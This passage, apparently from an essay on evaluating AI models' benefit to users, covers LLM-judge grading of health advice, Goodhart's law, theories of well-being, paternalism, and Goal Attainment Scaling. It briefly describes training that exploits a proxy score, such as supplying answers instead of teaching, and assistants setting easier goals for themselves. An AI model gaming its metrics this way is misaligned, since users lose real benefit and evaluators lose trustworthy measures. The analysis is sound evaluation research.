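|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 to 5.1 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1 to 5.4 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" on the researchers' scale.

Users might avoid the problem by explaining their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the user's profile to the question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4, but remained about a point below the scores from a judge who knew nothing about the user. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference because the two lists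 were almost the same.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The judge was a language model, and nobody checked its scores against those of human experts. Telling a judge that someone is ill, isolated and in debt may also prompt it to look harder for danger. And because the clients were invented, there were no real outcomes to compare the grades with. The study shows that a grade can change with what the grader knows, but not which grade better predicts what would happen to a real person.

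If a personalized assistant remembers the 17-year-old's illness and leaves out the calorie targets, a grader who sees only the question may mark the answer as incomplete. So graders need the same information about the user that the assistant has.

There is little evidence that expert grades of health advice predict how real users fare. The closest test is the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public struggled to use models that did well on their own. To find out whether grades are still useful for choosing between assistants, researchers would have to grade many assistants, try them all on real users, and see whether the ones with better grades also had better results. They would need many because even with 24 cancer trials, the correlation between the early and late effects could have been anywhere from weak to very strong.

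### What happens when developers train on a stand-in

A surrogate that works well for observing people may stop working once a developer uses it to choose or train an assistant, because a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target (Goodhart's law).

Part of the problem arises from selection alone. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a tutor. Their true effects on exam scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and so do the errors in the predicted effects. The version with the best prediction will look about 3.5 points better than average, but probably partly because of a lucky error. The developer still gains by choosing it, but on average by only about 1.8 points.

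Training on the score can do more damage than using it to choose among existing versions, because training creates new ones. It favours whatever raises the score most easily, including methods that nobody in the past data used. In the invented example, teaching students enough to raise their practice scores by 20 points might take months, while supplying the answers takes seconds. An expert at the workshop described a similar trick with notifications. Suppose that in past experiments, people who were active on day 7 also tended to be active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but activity on day 7 would then no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before.

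Combining several measures makes it harder for an assistant to learn to score well without helping, but training can still exploit flaws in the combined formula. Waiting longer also helps, as it did when Liang and colleagues trained their shopping chatbot on hindsight feedback. But an assistant trained on ratings from six months later could still learn to do things whose harms appear after a year.

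The developer should keep at least one measure, such as an unaided exam, out of training. If practice scores keep rising across versions while scores on that exam stay flat, the developer should stop using practice scores to choose between versions. The exam will also become less reliable if the developer keeps discarding versions until one happens to do well on it, so the developer should write new questions and occasionally compare exam scores with results a year later.

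## Who decides what counts as a benefit

An exam taken without AI can show whether students learned from an AI tutor, but not whether learning was the right goal. Somebody has to choose the outcome before anyone can measure it, and the user may disagree with the choice.

Nina, an invented user, is training to be a nurse. Her history of medicine module requires an essay on cholera and allows students to use AI. Nina wants an assistant to write the essay and does not want to learn to write essays. The assistant writes a good one. A month later, an evaluator tests Nina's own writing and finds no improvement. Whether the assistant has failed her depends on what is good for her, and philosophers have disagreed about that sort of question since Plato.

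### Three accounts of what is good for a person

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his division. Each kind supports a different measure of the assistant:

| What is good for a person | How the assistant could benefit Nina | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience (hedonism) | It spares her a miserable week | Her mood, at many moments over months |
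| Satisfied desires | It gives her the essay she asked for | Whether she gets what she wants |
| A list of goods, such as knowledge and friendship | It leaves her knowing more, or with more time for friends | Tests of knowledge, time spent with friends |

Hedonism supports satisfaction ratings only weakly. A rating records what Nina thought of the essay, while a hedonist would count all the pleasure and pain that follow from it, including any stress she later feels when she has to write a report by herself.

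The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. The machine could make someone believe for the rest of their life that they were writing a great novel. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. An assistant that convinced Nina she was a gifted writer would raise a milder version of the same problem. If she never found out, a hedonist would have trouble explaining what she had lost.

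Desire theories avoid this problem, since someone in the machine who wants to write a novel has not written one. But they need a rule for which desires count. Nina's desire for an essay by Friday may conflict with a desire about her life as a whole, such as becoming a nurse whose notes other people can rely on. Some desires come from ignorance. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what other lives are like. A common response is to count only what people would want if they were fully informed.

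An evaluator might therefore credit an assistant for teaching Nina to write, on the grounds that she would want to learn if she knew more. But as the encyclopedia points out, a desire someone would have is not one they do have, so fulfilling it does not satisfy any desire. If teaching Nina benefits her even though she does not want it, it must be good for some other reason, and the evaluator has moved to a list theory, perhaps without noticing.

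A list of goods can include learning that nobody asked for, and critics call such theories elitist for that reason. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the practical questions of who should write the list and whether it is acceptable to disregard people whose preferences do not match it. One compromise counts a good only if the person also enjoys or wants it. On that view, a writing lesson benefits Nina only if she comes to value it.

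### The paternalism objection

If an evaluator marks the assistant down because Nina did not learn to write, she could object as follows:

1. She is a competent adult and understands what she asked for.
2. She has decided that learning to write essays is not worth the effort.
3. The evaluator counts her lack of learning as a failure because learning would have been good for her.
4. The evaluator is therefore replacing her judgement about her own good with someone else's.
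5. It is wrong to do that to a competent adult.

The first premise would be false if Nina were 12. It would also be doubtful if she believed that reading the assistant's essay would prepare her for a written exam. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in the trial by Bastani and colleagues. Telling Nina about the exam would correct a factual mistake without changing her aims.

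The third premise does not cover every reason to test her writing. A nursing school may want its graduates to write clear notes because patients could otherwise get the wrong treatment. That reason is not paternalistic, because it concerns the patients' good rather than hers. However, it would justify testing her notes rather than her essays about cholera.

The fifth premise is plausible, but giving the assistant a low score imposes nothing on Nina, who still gets her essay. Someone can consistently believe that knowledge is good for everyone and that nobody should impose it. The objection becomes much stronger if the developer trains the assistant to raise the score, because the assistant may then give Nina lessons instead of essays.

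### "As judged by themselves"

*Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defends changing how choices are presented while leaving every option open, such as by moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria. Their test is that these changes should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sugden (2016), *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that this phrase has two meanings and that the book switches between them. In some passages it refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. This assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with settled preferences, and that mistakes keep the person from acting on those preferences. Sugden sees no good psychological reason to believe that such an agent exists. If the order of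 the food would affect even someone who made no mistakes, removing the mistakes does not reveal what that person really wants.

The other meaning covers people who admit that they lack self-control. At a dinner party, Thaler took away a bowl of cashew nuts that the guests were eating too quickly, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted the help, but he thinks such cases are much rarer than the book's argument requires. A man who eats fatty food for years because he believes it is harmless is eating sensibly by his own judgement, so he is not giving in to temptation.

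In his reply, *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares many nudges to satellite navigation, which chooses the route but not the destination. He accepts that this is mild paternalism, about means rather than ends. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control issue.

Sunstein concedes that some people have no earlier preference to respect. In one of his examples, Mary's employer could enrol her in a cheap health plan or a generous one, and she would be happy with whichever she got. The test would rule out a plan she disliked, but both of these plans pass, so Sunstein concludes that someone has to ask directly which would do her more good.

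Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, answers that even Mary's later approval may not be stable. Sunstein also describes a patient who agrees to an operation after a doctor emphasizes its benefits. That patient might read about the risks on a website just before surgery and wish he had refused. If people's judgements depend on how the options are presented, those judgements cannot determine how to present them.

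Sugden also thought the survey question made it too easy to say yes, and suggested looking at how many people use tools that restrain them. He cited a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" for gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. But in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people chose to limit their own use. So many people seem to acknowledge self-control problems in some activities, and an evaluator would have to find out whether essay writing is one of them.

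Much depends on what Nina says when nobody is steering her. If she wishes she had the patience to write her own essays, an assistant that encouraged her to do so would pass the test. If she has no settled view, she may be equally content with an assistant that writes essays by default and one that coaches by default, so her approval of either would not show which was better for her.

### Wanting only what one can get

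Nina may lack interest in writing because a teacher told her at 14 that she would never write well, and she later decided essays were a waste of time. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox's unchosen change of mind with deliberately giving up an aim one cannot achieve, which can be a sensible way to live.

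In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting women in a part of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until they learned about it from a government programme. If satisfied preferences were all that mattered, the programme would have made their lives worse by teaching them to want more.

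Nussbaum's answer is a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as being well nourished and using their imagination. The list concerns opportunities, so someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast. This approach would not require Nina to learn to write. An evaluator would ask whether the assistant could teach her if she wanted it to, whether she knows it could, and whether months of using it have made learning harder.

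An evaluator can easily abuse the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss anyone who disagrees. One safeguard is to make the rejected option easier to reach and see whether the preference changes. The assistant could offer to help Nina write one paragraph. If she is pleased with the result and wants to write another, her old view probably came partly from discouragement. If she finds writing it as tedious as she expected, the evaluator has less reason to doubt her.

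### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not treat satisfying a user's preferences as the goal at all. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, so what they say they want depends on the context. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect or adapt to bad conditions. Asking what a better-informed Nina would want helps when she lacks facts, but not when her values change, because the earlier and later Nina may be equally well informed.

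The paper also reinterprets the ratings that developers use for training. When raters call one answer more helpful than another, they are judging how good an example of its kind it is, not reporting what would be best for their own lives. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that these ratings do not update as users change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead evaluate an assistant against the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant would admit when it was unsure what the person wanted, help them understand a hard choice without making it for them, and consider their values as well as their latest request. It might write Nina's essay but mention that she will have to write one alone in the exam.

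This is a sensible description of good help, but it leaves out how often the assistant should bring up the exam and what it should do if Nina tells it to stop. It also leaves open who defines a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone affected should agree on the standards, which would make Nina one of many people deciding.

They accept that preferences are an adequate guide for narrow tasks where people know how to weigh one value against another, such as mathematics homework. That seems too generous. Homework is narrow, but students can still misjudge which kind of help will prepare them for an exam.

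### Giving up performance knowingly

People may also want an option that they know will produce worse results. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to play the role of a manager who assigns projects to either a human worker or an AI. For each project, participants saw the difference in expected accuracy between the two, in percentage points, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, from −100 to 100.

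The researchers modelled the choices as

P(assign to the human) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × accuracy difference + b₂ × enjoyment)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio b₁/b₂ is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of lost accuracy. In the first experiment, with 200 people, the ratio was about 3.5. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, people were equally likely to choose either worker when the human would enjoy the project by about 35 points more than usual, setting aside any general preference for one kind of worker. In the second experiment, the ratio rose with the importance of the project:

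| Importance of the project | Enjoyment points per point of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 |
| Medium | 4.03 |
| High | 6.11 |

So people would give up some performance for enjoyment, even when they could see the figures and the project was important. But they were deciding for imaginary workers, and the lost accuracy did not affect them. They might give up more or less if their own exam marks were at stake. The experiments also gave them exact figures for enjoyment and accuracy, which Nina does not have.

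An evaluator who counts only performance could record a user's deliberate choice as a failure. Using a language model as the judge would not solve this. Collins and colleagues gave 21 models the same decisions as people. When the stakes were high, 19 of the models put more weight on accuracy than people did, and when the stakes were low, 17 put more weight on enjoyment than people did. A model that judged assistants on users' behalf could apply a trade-off that few users would make.

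### Letting the user set the goals

Nina can set the goals and someone else can measure her progress, which respects her aims without relying on her opinion of the assistant. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (Kiresuk and Sherman, 1968) proposed a method for doing this in mental health services, with a separate scale written for each patient's goals before treatment. Each scale has five levels, where the expected result scores 0, better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones score −1 or −2.

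Suppose that Nina sets three goals for a term with six essays, and that each step on a scale is one essay, evening or question:

| Goal | Expected | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays handed in on time | 4 of 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Evenings a week free of coursework | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Questions about her essays that she can answer unaided | 6 of 10 | 6 | 0 |

The formula for combining the scores is

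T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √(0.7 Σw² + 0.3 (Σw)²)

Here x is the score for a goal and w is its weight, which is larger for goals that matter more. If Nina gives all three goals a weight of 1, then Σwx = 2, Σw² = 3 and (Σw)² = 9, so

T = 50 + 20 / √(2.1 + 2.7) = 50 + 20 / 2.19 ≈ 59

The square root is the standard deviation that the weighted total would have if each score had a standard deviation of 1 and any two goals had a correlation of 0.3. Dividing by it puts people with different numbers of goals on the same scale. If people set their goals without bias, T should average 50 across many people, with a standard deviation of about 10. Nina's 59 is therefore nearly one standard deviation better than expected. Her writing has not improved, but this does not lower her score because improving it was not one of her goals.

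The most obvious weakness is that goals can be set too low. If Nina had lowered each expected result by one step, the same term would have scored +2, +2 and +1, and T would have been 73. *Goal Attainment Scaling* (Turner Stokes, 2017), a practical guide for rehabilitation teams, recommends checking that the average T is close to 50, since over-cautious goals raise it. But a high average could also mean that the treatment worked better than expected.

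Random assignment deals with this more reliably. If everyone sets their goals before a computer randomly assigns each person to one of two assistants, the goals should be about equally easy in both groups. *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease* describes a trial of mobile-phone heart rehabilitation that followed this order. Random assignment does not help when goals are so easy that almost everyone scores +2, because such goals cannot show a difference between the assistants.

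*Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* (Berry, Marceau and Lunn, 2023) reports two other precautions, tried with 25 women in residential treatment for substance use. A calculator set the expected result between what each woman already did and the most she could realistically do. For instance, a woman who brought a notepad to 5 of 10 weekly meetings would have an expected result of 8. The researchers also secretly scaled "control goals", which the women had not chosen to work on. Women who received training in memory and self-control made more progress on their chosen goals than on the control goals, while women who received only the usual treatment did not. The study was small and did not assign the women at random, but control goals are useful for separating the effect of help with a goal from general improvement.

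The method is also slow. Berry and colleagues cite earlier research in which setting and scaling three goals took two to four hours. A developer could do this with a sample of users, but would probably be tempted to have the assistant do it for everyone.

### Goals that come from the assistant

An assistant that helps set the goals it is judged by can make its own success easier. In *Designing an AI Health Coach and Studying its Utility* (2019), six physical therapists rated exercise goals chosen by an AI coach as safer, more useful and more achievable than the alternatives, but also as easier. Choosing easier goals may be good coaching, but success at meeting them would be a poor basis for comparing the coach with one that set harder goals.

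Users may not notice where their goals came from. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace who had shaped the goals in 638 real conversations with chatbots. The chatbots accounted for 11% to 26% of the shaping overall, but introduced about a third of the detailed requirements in writing tasks. When 10 people saw this kind of analysis of their own conversations, their estimates of who had contributed what changed by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. So Nina could sincerely describe an aim as her own when the assistant had suggested it.

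Help with goals can still be valuable. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire or with no support. The analysis covered the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. The AI coach's users had much more specific goals than the others, and reported 0.33 standard deviations more progress than people with no support. But they reported only 0.08 standard deviations more progress than the questionnaire group, a difference that could easily be chance. Immediately after setting their goals, they were 0.52 standard deviations more satisfied than the questionnaire group, so judging the coach by satisfaction would have exaggerated its advantage over the questionnaire.

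Even the progress figures are hard to compare, because the groups had different help in choosing their goals. The coach's users also felt more accountable for their progress, which may have made them work harder or rate their progress more generously. As with decision quality, the evaluator should therefore record the user's goals before the assistant can influence them.

Fixing the goals in advance creates a problem when the user's goals change for good reasons. Suppose Nina becomes fascinated by cholera halfway through the term and starts to write her own drafts. She hands in only three essays on time, has only two free evenings a week, and can answer eight questions about her essays. Her scores are now −1, −1 and +2, so T falls from 59 to 50, although she may think it was her best term so far.

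The evaluator could let Nina add or drop goals during the term, with a short explanation written without the assistant, and then report results for both the old goals and the new ones. She should set the new goals before anyone measures progress on them. Otherwise, she could choose whatever had gone well. If the two results differ, readers can see that the verdict depends on which goals they count.

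Some outcomes should count regardless of the user's goals. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* notes that American law prohibits abuse and neglect in those services, whatever goals a person has set. Similarly, an evaluator can check whether an assistant gave Nina dangerous medical advice without asking whether avoiding it was one of her goals.

### Who should do the measuring

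Suppose one of Nina's goals is to manage without the assistant by spring. If she succeeds, the developer loses a subscriber. A company that scores its assistant by return visits would record her success as a failure, and it has little financial reason to look for a better measure. The betting firm in Sugden's example reportedly complained that its panic button was hurting profits, even though everyone whose account was locked had asked for the lock.

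Even well-meaning providers can be poor judges of benefit. In *On the validity of goal attainment scaling as an outcome measure*, therapists' ratings of whether clients had reached their goals poorly predicted every other outcome in the study. Clients' own ratings were significantly related to most of the outcomes, but not to how well they adjusted to life in the community, which was one of the most important in the long term. Neither set of ratings was a good substitute for measuring the outcomes directly.

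The developer can pay for the study, supply the versions to be compared and collect simple records, such as how often people use each version. But it should not choose the goals, score the results or decide whether to publish them. Someone with no stake in the product should help users turn their goals into scales, and the person who scores the results should not know which version each user had.

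Outside evaluators have interests too. Nina's university is in a good position to test her, but it wants its students to learn. It might add essay writing to her goals because it thinks she should care about it. The university should report her writing scores separately, as an outcome that matters to the university. A consumer organization or a public research institute would have less reason to change her goals, but it would need access to her personal information. Nina could limit this by sharing her goals and results while keeping her conversations with the assistant private.
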